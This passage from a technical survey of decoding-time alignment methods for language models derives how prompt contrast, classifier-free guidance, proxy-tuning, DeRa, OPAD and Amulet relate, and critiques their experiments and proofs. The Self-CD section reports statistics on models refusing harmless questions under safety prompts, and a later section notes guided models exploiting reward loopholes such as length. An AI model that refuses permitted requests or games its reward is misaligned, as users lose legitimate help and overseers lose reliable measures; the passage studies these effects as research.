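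Linear Alignment keeps the base logits in the sum, which gives some protection, but amplification weakens it. If a prompt contrast had the same two probabilities as "NetMessage", guidance with w = 3 would multiply the base probability by 37,500 cubed. The token's weight before rescaling would be about 4, compared with 0.9 for a token with probability 0.9 in both runs. Two runs of the same model will rarely disagree so widely, but *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) still adds a plausibility threshold of this kind to prompt guidance. The paper reports that the threshold works well in practice, although it departs from the method's probabilistic interpretation.

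Li, Holtzman and colleagues also describe a special case in which the expert and the amateur are the same model, but the amateur is given only part of the prompt. The score is then the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the continuation, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Comparing a run that has a principle in its prompt with one that doesn't gives exactly this quantity.

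### Classifier-free guidance

The same update reached language models from image generation, about half a year before Linear Alignment. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, compute

log π(i) = log π(i without prompt) + γ · [ log π(i with prompt) − log π(i without prompt) ]

and rescale the result. The number γ is the guidance strength w. Image models need special training to work without a caption, whereas a language model can simply start reading after the prompt.

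Gao and colleagues say they are the first to amplify the changes in a single model's distribution for preference alignment, and their discussion of earlier work does not mention classifier-free guidance. Without the normalisation, Linear Alignment's update is identical to that of classifier-free guidance. Linear Alignment adds the derivation from a divergence limit and the application to general and personal preferences.

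Sanchez and colleagues replace the unprompted run with one that uses a prompt to move away from, which they call negative prompting. For a chatbot, they used its default instruction, which asked for "an appropriate response", and contrasted it with the same instruction asking for a sad one. The two prompts differ only in the kind of response they request, so any effect of simply having an instruction cancels. This is also closer to equation 11, which compares the wanted preference with other preferences rather than with no stated preference.

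To test this, they drew 1,740 random combinations of 25 such instructions and 46 questions and generated two answers to each, one with ordinary prompting and one with a guidance strength between 1 and 6. Then 71 people cast 611 votes comparing the answers, without knowing which was which. At a strength of 3, the guided answer won 75% of votes for following the instruction and 52% for relevance to the question, so relevance had not suffered. Relevance declined from a strength of 4. The position of the peak is approximate because each strength received only about 100 votes.

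On tasks with a checkable answer, amplification began to hurt performance at much lower strengths. The smallest code-writing model in the same work solved 11.0% of programming problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at a strength of 2. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 22.0% without guidance and 17.6% at a strength of 2. Guidance makes the model's answers less varied, so extra attempts help less.

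### Self-CD: the same contrast with the sign reversed

*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shares five authors with Linear Alignment, uses the prompt contrast to make a model less cautious. Chat models often refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and a system prompt that stresses safety makes this worse. Their method, Self-CD, runs the model with and without that prompt and subtracts α times the contrast from the prompted logits. The paper describes subtracting probabilities, but it applies softmax to the result, which suggests logits. This is equivalent to adding 1 − α times the contrast to the unprompted logits, so the guidance strength is 1 − α.

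The table restates their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on this scale. The refusals are to safe questions from the XSTest test set, and GPT-4 classified which responses were refusals.

| α | Guidance strength w | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safety prompt alone) | 1 | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38.8% |
| 1 (no safety prompt) | 0 | 38.0% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 27.6% |
| 2 | −1 | 19.2% |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 10.0% |
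| 3 | −2 | 17.2% |

At α = 1 the safety prompt's effect should cancel completely, and all four models in the experiment refuse at the same rates as they do without the prompt. This match would be unlikely if the method first divided the contrast by its length. Given the shared authors, it is weak further evidence that the Linear Alignment experiments skipped the normalisation too.

Refusals fall steadily as the model moves away from the safety prompt, then rise again at w = −2. The direction therefore carries information about refusal well outside the range that any ordinary prompt would produce, but not without limit. Shi and colleagues compared values of α on the same questions they used to report the 10.0%, which biases that figure downward. On their own test set, which also consists of safe questions with harmful words, the same setting reduced refusals from 22.3% without the safety prompt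 to 15.3%.

The answers to genuinely dangerous questions were judged nearly as safe as before. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) argues against using the same sign for the refusal contrast on every query. Some methods always add the contrast for safety, while Self-CD always subtracts it for helpfulness, and neither approach can reduce unnecessary refusals while keeping the necessary ones.

These methods measure their step from different starting points, which makes their settings easy to misread. In the personal-preference test of Gao and colleagues, which of four answers is right depends on a randomly chosen description of the user. A model that had not seen the description would be right about 25% of the time. The reported accuracy at a step size of 0 is roughly two-thirds, so the description must already be in the prompt there, and the step must start from the prompted logits. The algorithm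 printed in the paper, however, starts from the unprompted logits.

| Method and task | Update | Best reported setting | Guidance strength w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance, chatbot instructions | base + γ · contrast | 3 | 3 |
| Classifier-free guidance, code, smallest model | base + γ · contrast | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Self-CD, fewer refusals | prompted − α · contrast | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Linear Alignment, personal preferences | prompted + α · contrast | about 3 | about 4, if not normalised |

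### What the contrast measures

Bayes' rule gives the contrast a concrete meaning. Write c for the principle, x for the question and the answer so far, and i for the next token. Then

π(i | x, c) / π(i | x) = P(c | x, i) / P(c | x)

The right-hand side is the probability that the input contained the principle after seeing token i, divided by the same probability before seeing the token. Since P(c | x) is the same for every token, it cancels in the softmax. Up to a constant, the contrast for token i is therefore log P(c | x, i), the model's estimate of how well the token fits the principle.

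In the example, the ratio is 1.49 for "Wow" and 0.82 for "Some". If 20% of the people who ask about mathematicians are children, an answer that opens with "Wow" raises the probability that this user is a child to 30%, and one that opens with "Some" lowers it to 16%.

Adding w times the contrast to the base logits therefore gives

π(i) = π₀(i) · P(c | x, i)ʷ / Z

This is the tilted distribution with log P(c | x, i) as the reward and β = 1/w. Ordinary prompting is the case β = 1.

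P(c | x, i) is exactly the value function if the reward for a finished response is P(c | response), the probability, judged from the whole text, that the principle was in the input. The Q of a token is the average of this reward over everything the base model might write next. For a consistent probability model, that average equals P(c | x, i), because the current estimate always equals the average of later estimates. The contrast is the logarithm of this Q. When tokens differ little in Q, the logarithm is nearly linear, and the contrast is proportional to the advantage.

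Under the same assumptions, guidance with a positive w tilts the model towards higher true Q, so the finished responses fit the principle, on average, at least as well as the base model's.

The guarantee covers only how recognisable the principle is in the text, so an answer can be clearly written for a child and still be wrong about Euclid. In Gao and colleagues' introductory example, the amplified answer about mathematicians includes the stage direction "(giggles)", which is strong evidence of a young audience but explains nothing. Shi and colleagues provide more systematic evidence in their work on Self-CD, where the first words of the response that a safety prompt raised most were words of refusal. Under the model's probabilities, a refusal is good evidence that the prompt asked for safety, whether or not the question is dangerous. The contrast would equal the gradient of the Q that the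 user cares about only if fitting the principle and satisfying the user were the same thing.

Guiding each token separately introduces another approximation. Sanchez and colleagues write the formula for a whole text and then apply it token by token, but for strengths other than 1 the results differ, because each token's distribution has its own normalizing constant Z. Suppose one token leads equally often to endings with P(c) of 0 and 0.6, and another always leads to endings with P(c) of 0.3. Token-level guidance scales the probabilities of both tokens by the same factor, since both average 0.3. Tilting finished texts with w = 3 would favour the first token by a factor of four, because the cubes average 0.108 and 0.027.

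The Bayes reading also explains why the contrast should fade during an answer. As the text makes the principle evident, each further token adds less evidence for it. In *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that their prompt-guided method, OPAD, diverged most from the base model early in the response. A normalised step would remove this fading by keeping the update as large at the end of the answer as at the start.

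### When the principle is strong

Zhu and colleagues object that Linear Alignment needs "subtle" principles. Its derivation relies on a first-order Taylor expansion around the base model, which becomes inaccurate when a principle changes the output a great deal. They give this as one of two possible reasons why OPAD's lead over Linear Alignment was larger for personal preferences than for general helpfulness and harmlessness. This explanation is a conjecture, because they did not measure the error in the gradient.

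They instead define the log-ratio as the reward and maximise it with a KL penalty, here measured from the prompted model. The exact solution is a tilted distribution, which requires no Taylor expansion. But adding a fixed multiple of the logit difference, as Linear Alignment probably does in practice, also tilts the distribution exactly by the log-ratio, however strong the principle. The objection is therefore sound against the published derivation but is a much weaker criticism of the update itself.

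The log-ratio still has to be justified as a reward. Zhu and colleagues argue that moving the prompted model away from the unprompted one brings it closer to what people want if the unprompted model matches people's preferences poorly, the principle matches them well, and the unprompted model covers a broader range of outputs. The condition on the principle assumes most of what the argument is meant to show.

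Strong principles cause trouble because guidance amplifies a change that is already large. If a principle raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, guidance with w = 3 raises it to 0.9999, which removes nearly all the remaining variety. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may miss nuances when the prompted and unprompted distributions barely overlap, and that strict adherence to principles can make answers formulaic.

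### What the model must already understand

Every method in this family depends on how the model interprets the principle. If the model does not respond to the principle, the contrast is zero or noise, and if it misinterprets the principle, the contrast amplifies the error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results partly depend on the model's understanding of the principle, and they chose Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct because both follow instructions well.

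According to Zhu and colleagues, OPAD needs a model that already has the knowledge to answer but follows the principle only partially when prompted. Their results across model sizes are consistent with this. On tasks that ask for a particular persona, with Llama-3-70B as the judge, OPAD beat the unprompted Vicuna-7B in 74.8% of comparisons and lost in 7.0%. With Pythia-2.8B, a smaller and weaker model, it won 26.3% and lost 30.8%. With Vicuna-33B, which already follows prompts better, it won 63.5% and lost 10.0%.

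## Directions taken from other models, reward models and labelled data

A prompt contrast can amplify only the model's existing interpretation of a written principle. When preference data is available, the direction can instead come from a model trained on that data, such as a fine-tuned language model, a reward model, or a small network that takes the base model's internal state as input. Most of these methods apply the same kind of update, so they differ mainly in the data and training they require beforehand.

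### Subtracting an untuned model from a tuned one

Fine-tuning changes a model's next-token distribution, and that change can serve as a direction for another model. In emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, two small models steer a large one:

log π(i) = log π_large(i) + [ log π_small, tuned(i) − log π_small, untuned(i) ]

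followed by rescaling. By the identity behind DPO, the bracket is the reward for which the small tuned model is optimal, divided by β, and the formula tilts the large model by it.

Each token takes one pass of the large model and two of the small ones. The small tuned model's output matches the combination's on most tokens, so it can draft several tokens at a time for the other two models to check. Mitchell and colleagues generated the same text nearly 2.5 times faster this way.

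Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, apply the same formula to logits, which gives the same probabilities, and call the method proxy-tuning. They added the difference in logits between the chat and untuned versions of Llama-2-7B to the logits of the untuned 70B model. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for toxicity.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
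|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closes a reported 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its chat version. But the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% by the same measure, which means much of the 88% doesn't depend on the large model. On arithmetic, proxy-tuning closes only about half of the gap.

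Proxy-tuning with a 7B model specialised in writing code usually did worse than the 7B model alone. On one set of Python problems, the 7B model scored 53.6%, the proxy-tuned 13B model 42.8% and the proxy-tuned 70B model 50.6%. The formula is equivalent to the small specialist plus the difference between a large and a small general model. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that this difference does little to improve a model that has already specialised.

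The regrouped formula is also unreliable on rare tokens, the same weakness that led contrastive decoding to pick "NetMessage". Mitchell and colleagues tried applying the large-to-small probability ratio only to the small tuned model's most likely tokens. Keeping the top 95% of probability reduced factual errors per answer from 0.300 to 0.289, but keeping 90% or 80% raised them to about 0.35, so it isn't clear that the filter helps.

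Subtracting logits also requires models with the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by combining predictions for the next byte instead of the next token. It steers Llama-3.1-8B with a tuned and an untuned 1B model from another family, and the combination consistently beats both the 8B base model and the tuned 1B model.

### Why scaling the difference changes β

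If the tuned and untuned models are the same size, the difference can go back onto the model it came from. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call this DeRa:

logits = base + w · ( aligned − base )

Here w works like the guidance strength, with the aligned model at w = 1.

For a single choice, varying w is the same as varying β. Suppose the aligned model is the optimum for a reward r with penalty β, so that its log-ratio to the base model is r/β plus a constant. Then

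π(i) = π₀(i) · [ π_β(i) / π₀(i) ]ʷ / Z = π₀(i) · exp( w · r(i)/β ) / Z′

This is the tilted distribution with β/w in place of β. Doubling the change that β = 1 made to the logits in the plant example gives 2.0, 3.3 and 4.2, the values in the β = 0.5 row of the earlier table. The calculation doesn't require the reward or the original β.

Liu, Guo and colleagues prove the same identity for whole responses. Since Z is again out of reach there, they mix the logits token by token, which is an approximation, as it was for prompt guidance. To see the error, write E for the average over everything the base model might write after token i. A model that is optimal over whole responses has the next-token distribution

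π_β(i) = π₀(i) · E[ exp(r/β) | i ] / Z

Retraining with β/w would replace the average with E[ exp(w·r/β) | i ]. Mixing logits instead raises the old average to the power w. The two agree when nothing after token i can change the reward, as at the end of a response. Otherwise, for w above 1, mixing undervalues tokens whose continuations vary widely in reward.

For example, suppose a risky token leads equally often to answers with rewards of 0 and 2, while a safe token always leads to a reward of 1.43. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 4.19 for both, so the aligned model raises their probabilities by the same factor, and so does any mixture. A model retrained at β = 0.5 would favour the risky token by a factor of 1.6.

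In practice the error seems to be small. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained summarisation models at several values of β from 0.2 to 0.01 and compared them with mixtures at strengths from 0.5 to 10. When the language model PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 test posts, the mixtures and retrained models had similar win rates, even at strengths above 1. Both sets of results also showed that the original β of 0.1 had kept the model too close to its starting point. Large strengths can still ruin the text. At a strength of 10, a chat model refusing to explain how to fake a credit card began to run words together.

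The derivation also assumes that training found the exact optimum for the intended reward, which it rarely does. In practice, w scales the implicit reward, which is whatever the model learned in training, including loopholes. In a toy experiment where the reward depended only on a summary's length, stronger mixing earned more reward but produced worse summaries.

DeRa runs two full-size models, which doubles the time and memory. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) offer two ways to reduce this. The first trains a model to imitate the mixed distribution, so the user runs only that model. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model this way for 200 steps, using a version with further reinforcement learning as the aligned model. At w = 1.5, the trained model solved 41% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 38% for the aligned model and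 30% for the original. The competition has only 30 problems, so the lead over the aligned model is about one problem.

Their second method keeps w adjustable. It copies the model's bottom layer, trains only the copy, and runs the input through the network with and without the copy before mixing the two sets of logits. Users store one model, but the cache of intermediate results still doubles. With a 7B model at w = 2, scores for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.0 out of 10 before preference training to 5.6. Zhu, Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which contained only single-turn conversations. But DeRa, using a model fully tuned on the same data, scored 8.3 at the same w, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

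### Scoring each candidate token

A reward model can also steer the text directly, without a tuned language model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k most likely next tokens, append each in turn to the text so far, and compute

score(i) = base model's output for i + w · r( text so far + i )

The software then picks the candidate with the highest score or samples from the softmax of the scores. If the base model's output is a logit, sampling at temperature 1 gives a tilted distribution over the k candidates with β = 1/w, where the reward of the unfinished text replaces Q. Each token requires k evaluations of the reward model, and the main experiments use k = 10.

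Using a reward model to score unfinished responses is questionable, because reward models learn from finished ones. For responses longer than 128 tokens, *TreeBoN* (2024) found little correlation between the reward for the first third and the reward for the whole response, even when the fragment ended at a natural break. Consistent with this, Khanov and colleagues found that as they increased w, the weight on the reward, the average reward of finished responses rose and then fell, even though they measured it with the same reward model that guided the text. They suspect that a large w favours short-term reward.

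Controlled decoding, by Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, estimates Q itself. A network called a prefix scorer learns V, the expected final reward if the base model completes the text, and the update is

π(i) = π₀(i) · exp( V( text so far + i ) / β ) / Z

This is the tilted distribution again, the optimum when Mudgal and colleagues apply the penalised objective to each token.

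They train the scorer in one of two ways:

- The base model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from every prefix. A single continuation may be lucky or unlucky, but the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, which is V.
- The scorer learns from any existing set of responses. Its target for a prefix is the average of its own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and the true reward enters only at the end. Training this way requires no new responses, but it does require access to the base model's probabilities.

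V accounts for later tokens by assuming that the base model will write them without steering. V is 1 for the risky token above and 1.43 for the safe one. At β = 0.5, controlled decoding therefore favours the safe token by a factor of 2.4, while the optimum over whole responses favours the risky one, because a steered model would reach the good ending more often. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the objective over whole responses.

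### Moving the hidden states

RE-Control also learns a value function, but it reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to its logits. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, describe the method and extend it. A reward model scores finished responses, and a three-layer network V learns to predict that score from the state s at each token. When the model generates text, the software adds a correction u to the state and repeatedly moves it uphill:

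u ← u + α · ∇V( s + u )

Ashrafi and colleagues take 100 of these steps at every token, so this is not a single-step method, although each step runs only the small network. The corrected state also feeds into the computation of later tokens, whereas a change to the logits affects later text only through the token it selects. The formula has no penalty or constraint on divergence, so only the step size α and the number of steps limit divergence. Average reward fell when they raised either too far.

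Pref-CTRL keeps this procedure and changes how V learns. To the original regression loss it adds two terms:

margin loss = −log σ( V(preferred) − V(rejected) )

regulariser = ( V(generated) − V(preferred) )²

The function σ converts a difference in scores to a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The margin loss trains V directly on the preference pairs. The regulariser keeps the value of the model's own responses close to that of the preferred ones, to discourage over-optimisation. With the margin loss alone, some win rates fell below those of RE-Control.

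How much Pref-CTRL improves on RE-Control depends on the judge. For Vicuna-7B on questions from Reddit, the win rate against human-preferred answers rose from 66.8% to 73.5% with a Llama model as judge, but only from 53.5% to 53.7% with GPT-5.1. The paper marks the second gain, two more wins in 1,000, as statistically significant at the 5% level, which is hard to believe if each prompt counts once.

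### Comparison with prompt contrast

| Source of the direction | Needed beforehand | Are later tokens taken into account? | Errors it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt contrast | A written principle | Yes, as far as they reveal the principle | The model's misreadings of the principle |
| Tuned minus untuned model | A tuned model and its untuned original | Yes, through the tuned model's training | Flaws in the preference data and loopholes learned in tuning |
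| Reward of the partial text | A reward model | No | The reward model's errors, made worse by unfinished text |
| Learned value function | A reward model and scored responses | Yes, assuming the base model continues | The reward model's errors and the scorer's own |
| Edited hidden states, Pref-CTRL | A reward model, preference pairs and access to hidden states | Yes, as predicted from the current state | The same, plus wrong values for states unlike those in training |

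Prompt contrast takes far less work to redirect than the other sources, since a new preference needs only one new sentence. Each of the others needs a model already trained for the new preference, or new data to train one. However, preference pairs can capture preferences that people show in their choices but can't put into words, and can correct a model that misinterprets the instruction.

Errors in a learned score can also be hard to spot. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists limited transparency and sensitivity to adversarial inputs among the weaknesses of reward- and value-guided decoding. People can at least inspect a principle, though not its effect on the logits. The update works the same way for good and bad directions, so a bad one will push the model towards unwanted behaviour just as readily.

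## What further steps add: repeated updates at one token and look-ahead

A method could update the next-token distribution several times before sampling, rather than once, or estimate what would follow each candidate token. In the published methods that start from a prompt contrast, repeated updates only raise the guidance strength. Look-ahead can change which tokens the update favours, but it usually requires a trained value function or many complete responses.

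### OPAD: an exact solution with the same update

Zhu and colleagues designed OPAD to avoid the Taylor expansion in Linear Alignment. Write π_c for the model with the principle in its prompt. Their objective (equation 5) is to maximise

expected reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_c)

and the solution at each token (equation 6) is a tilted distribution built on the prompted model:

π(i) = π_c(i) · exp( r(i)/β ) / Z

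The reward (equation 4) is the log-ratio of the prompted to the unprompted probability, summed over the current token and the one before it. Zhu and colleagues include the previous token because neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other. But the software has already chosen that token, so its log-ratio adds the same number to every candidate's reward and cancels when Z rescales the result. What remains is

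π(i) = π₀(i) · [ π_c(i) / π₀(i) ]^(1 + 1/β) / Z′

OPAD is therefore prompt guidance with w = 1 + 1/β. The experiments use β = 1 for general preferences and β = 2 for personal ones, which correspond to guidance strengths of 2 and 1.5. When β is very large, OPAD is nearly identical to the prompted model, and the strength is never below 1 for any positive β.

The KL term in this objective doesn't keep the policy near the base model. The expected log-ratio equals KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ π_c), so the whole objective can be rewritten as

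KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1 + β) · KL(π ‖ π_c)

OPAD rewards divergence from the base model and penalises divergence from the prompted one. How far it moves from the base model therefore depends on how far the prompt has already moved the model.

OPAD's experiments also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In the earlier example, where a child asks about famous mathematicians, "Wow" becomes more probable than "Some" at w = 1.67. The answer would still open with "Some" at β = 2, but with "Wow" at β = 1. Raising w further wouldn't change the first token.

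One reported experiment does not fit the published equations. Zhu and colleagues compared rewards that cover one, two, three or four tokens, with a discount on earlier tokens in the longer versions. The terms for earlier tokens cancel, so all four versions should produce identical text under greedy decoding. Yet against ordinary prompting, the one-token version won 30.3% of comparisons with both Vicuna and Mistral, while the two-token version won 35.8% with Vicuna and 38.3% with Mistral. If each version was tested on a different random sample of 400 prompts, chance could explain part of this, but two gaps of that size in the same direction would be unusual.

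The code may differ from equation 4. For instance, it might add the previous position's log-ratios for the whole vocabulary, which wouldn't cancel because they differ between candidates. That update would favour tokens that the principle had favoured one position earlier, and the paper gives no argument for doing this. Anyone reproducing OPAD should check the released code before relying on w = 1 + 1/β.

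### Amulet: many updates at each token

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, argue that Linear Alignment is too basic to approximate a user's preferences well. They treat each token as a separate online learning problem, in which a learner makes a series of choices and bases each one on the results so far. The procedure for one token is:

1. Run the model with and without the preference prompt. The prompted distribution is the first policy, π₁.
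2. Give each candidate token a utility, α · [ log π_t(i) − log π₀(i) ], where π_t is the current policy.
3. Find the policy that maximises the total utility from all rounds so far, with two penalties: λ times the KL divergence from π₁, counted once per round, and 1/η times the KL divergence from π_t.
4. Make that the current policy, return to step 2, and sample from the policy reached at iteration T.

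Step 3 has a closed-form solution (equation 6):

log π_{t+1}(i) = [ η · Σ u_s(i) + ηλt · log π₁(i) + log π_t(i) ] / ( ηλt + 1 ) + constant

where u_s is the utility in round s and the sum runs over rounds 1 to t. The model runs only twice per token, however many rounds follow, and the rest is cheap arithmetic on the two sets of log-probabilities.

For the same reason, the later rounds have no new information. Write D(i) for the prompt contrast, log π₁(i) − log π₀(i), and suppose that every policy up to round t has the form

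log π_s(i) = log π₀(i) + w_s · D(i) + constant

The first policy does, with w₁ = 1. The utility in round s is then α · w_s · D(i), again up to a constant. Substituting this into the update rule gives log π₀(i) a coefficient of (ηλt + 1)/(ηλt + 1), which is 1. The next policy therefore has the same form, and its strength is

w_{t+1} = [ ηα · (w₁ + … + w_t) + ηλt + w_t ] / ( ηλt + 1 )

By induction, every policy that Amulet computes lies on the line through the base and prompted log-probabilities, so the iterations change only how far along that line the policy sits.

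Zhang and colleagues settle on α = λ = 2 and η = 10. The first update then has a strength of (20 + 20 + 1)/21, or about 1.95, almost the same as OPAD at β = 1. Most of their runs did best with between 40 and 80 iterations. The table applies the same settings to the mathematicians example, where the base logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the contrast is −0.2, 0.4 and 0. The strengths are calculated from the published rules, not measured.

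| Update | w | "Some" | "Wow" | "Here" | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPAD, β = 2 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| OPAD, β = 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Amulet, one update | 1.95 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Amulet, T = 40 | 5.22 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Amulet, T = 80 | 5.92 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

At T = 60, w is 5.63, so adding 5.63 times the contrast to the base logits gives the same distribution in one step, with one parameter to tune instead of four. If Linear Alignment uses the raw contrast, its best reported setting corresponds to a strength of about 4, which Amulet reaches after about 12 iterations. In that case, comparing the two methods at their usual settings compares two guidance strengths. An experiment to show that the iterations help would have to run Linear Alignment with the matching step size.

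### Why the strength keeps growing

The growth occurs because Amulet recomputes the utility from the current policy in each round. A token that becomes more probable in one round gets a higher utility in the next, even though nothing new from the model indicates that the user would like it. If the utility stayed at its first value, α · D(i), the iterations would settle at w = 1 + α/λ, which is the OPAD solution with β = λ/α. The first update already comes close to that solution.

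The penalty can contain this feedback only when λ is larger than α, in which case w approaches λ/(λ − α). With α = 1 and λ = 2, the limit would be 2. When the two are equal, as in the chosen settings, w grows without limit but slowly. It is roughly log T + 1.55 after T iterations, so each doubling of T adds about 0.7. When α is larger, w grows as a power of T. With α = 4 and λ = 2, w would pass 100 before the sixtieth iteration, and the policy would then nearly always choose the token with the largest contrast, however low its probability under the base model.

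The learning rate η has little influence. With α = λ = 2 and 40 iterations, raising it from 2 to 20 moves w only from 5.1 to 5.2. The number of iterations therefore controls the size of the update, as a step size normally would, and stopping early limits the divergence. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that too many iterations overfit a utility that only approximates the user's real preference.

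### The convergence proof

Zhang and colleagues claim that the policy converges at a linear rate, meaning that each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining KL divergence from the optimum. That seems to conflict with a strength that grows without limit. Their proof (Appendix A.2) sets α = 1 and requires 1 − ηλ − η to lie between 0 and 1. At their settings, η = 10 and λ = 2, this quantity is −29. No combination in the ranges they searched (η from 2 upwards and λ from 1 upwards) satisfies the condition.

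The claimed rate fails even where the condition holds. For α = 1, λ = 2 and η = 0.2, the proof implies that each update leaves at most 40% of the divergence. The limit is w = 2, and the first update moves w from 1 to 1.14. For a small contrast, the divergence is proportional to the square of the remaining distance to the limit, so about 73% of the divergence remains after that update.

One step of the proof explains the failure. It assumes that

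⟨ ∇u*(π*) − ∇u_{t+1}(π_{t+1}), π* − π_{t+1} ⟩ ≤ 0

where π* is the optimum. With the utility that the proof uses, the left-hand side equals KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π*), which is never negative and is zero only at the optimum. The inequality points the wrong way. This does not make Amulet's outputs worse, but the theory gives no reason to expect that more iterations bring the policy closer to what the user wants.

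Amulet's framework could still do more than rescale a contrast. Zhang and colleagues note that the utility may come from other sources, such as interaction with people or feedback from an environment. If each round brought in a new measurement, the updates could produce policies that rescaling the contrast can't reach. With a fixed reward, repeating the update would again add little, because a single tilt is already the exact optimum under a KL penalty.

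### A two-token example of look-ahead

Repeating the update at one token cannot show what a token leads to. Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, with probability ½ each. The second is either good or bad, and the base model picks the good one with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The response gets a reward r, where exp(r/β) = 9, if the second token is good, and a reward of 0 if it is bad.

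The tilted distribution over whole responses multiplies the probability of each good response by 9. The four weights are

- A then good: 0.5 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.45
- A then bad: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- B then good: 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 4.05
- B then bad: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

They add up to 5, so the optimal policy picks B with probability 4.10/5 = 0.82 and ends well 90% of the time.

If we now apply the tilt token by token, using only the reward that each token earns immediately, A and B each keep probability ½, because neither earns anything by itself. The tilt then raises the probability of a good second token to 0.50 after A and 0.99 after B. The policy succeeds about 74% of the time, because half of its responses still start with A, the worse first token.

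A stronger tilt on the second token can make up for this, but without look-ahead the policy needs about 0.73 nats of divergence to succeed 90% of the time, twice as much as the optimal policy. The good token is improbable after A, so forcing it takes far more KL divergence than choosing B instead of A.

What the first token lacks is an estimate of its future. Under the whole-response objective, the correct score for a token is

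β · log E[ exp(r/β) | token ]

where E averages over everything the base model might write next. With β = 1, this is log 1.8 = 0.59 for A and log 8.2 = 2.10 for B. Of the difference of 1.52, about 1.07 is the additional reward that the steered policy can expect after B. The other 0.44 is the divergence it saves, because steering the second token costs 0.51 nats after A and only 0.07 after B.

### How value functions and best-of-N look ahead

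A value function approximates this score. For example, the prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues predicts the average reward if the base model finishes the text, which is 0.1r after A and 0.9r after B. Tilting the first token by that average and the second by the reward gives B a probability of 0.85. This is slightly too high, but the objective is only 0.004 below its optimum.

Best-of-N looks ahead without any estimate, because the reward model scores only finished responses. Selecting a successful response also keeps its first token. If the reward has only two levels, the selected responses follow a tilted distribution exactly, and for best-of-3 that distribution has 7 in place of 9.

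| Method | Probability of B | Success | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| Tilt on immediate reward | 0.50 | 74% | 0.29 |
| The same, strong enough for 90% | 0.50 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Tilt on average future reward | 0.85 | 92% | 0.41 |
| Tilted whole-response distribution | 0.82 | 90% | 0.37 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.80 | 88% | 0.32 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.85 | 94% | 0.46 |

Best-of-N generates N complete responses for each answer, while a value function must be trained for each new preference. Once trained, a scorer with one output per vocabulary token can rate all candidate tokens in a single call. In *Alignment on the Fly*, Huang (2025) describes models of this general kind, which anticipate upcoming text and give each token its own reward. According to the talk's summary, which doesn't name the task, generation time fell from 14 hours to 20 seconds.

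Prompt contrast needs neither, because in a consistent probability model it already accounts for later tokens. In the example, suppose the principle is nine times as likely to have been in the input when the ending is good as when it is bad. Then the prompted model is the tilted distribution, and it picks B with probability 0.82 and succeeds 90% of the time without amplification.

Amplification distorts this look-ahead. At w = 2, guidance applied token by token gives B a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.89 under the tilted distribution over whole responses. Zhu and colleagues apply OPAD token by token because that is easy to compute.

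Where a trustworthy reward exists for finished responses, searching with that reward can also find improvements that the contrast misses.

### Steering with repeated rollouts

Entesari and colleagues combine this kind of search with a limit on divergence. Their method, MISVO, keeps the model's weights fixed and optimises a set of steering vectors for each prompt. It adds the steering vector u_t to the model's last hidden state at position t, just before the final layer computes the logits.

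The objective is the expected reward of a finished response minus λ times a penalty on the steering vectors. The search then runs in rounds:

1. Start with all vectors at zero, so that the model is the base model.
2. Write K complete responses with the current vectors and score them.
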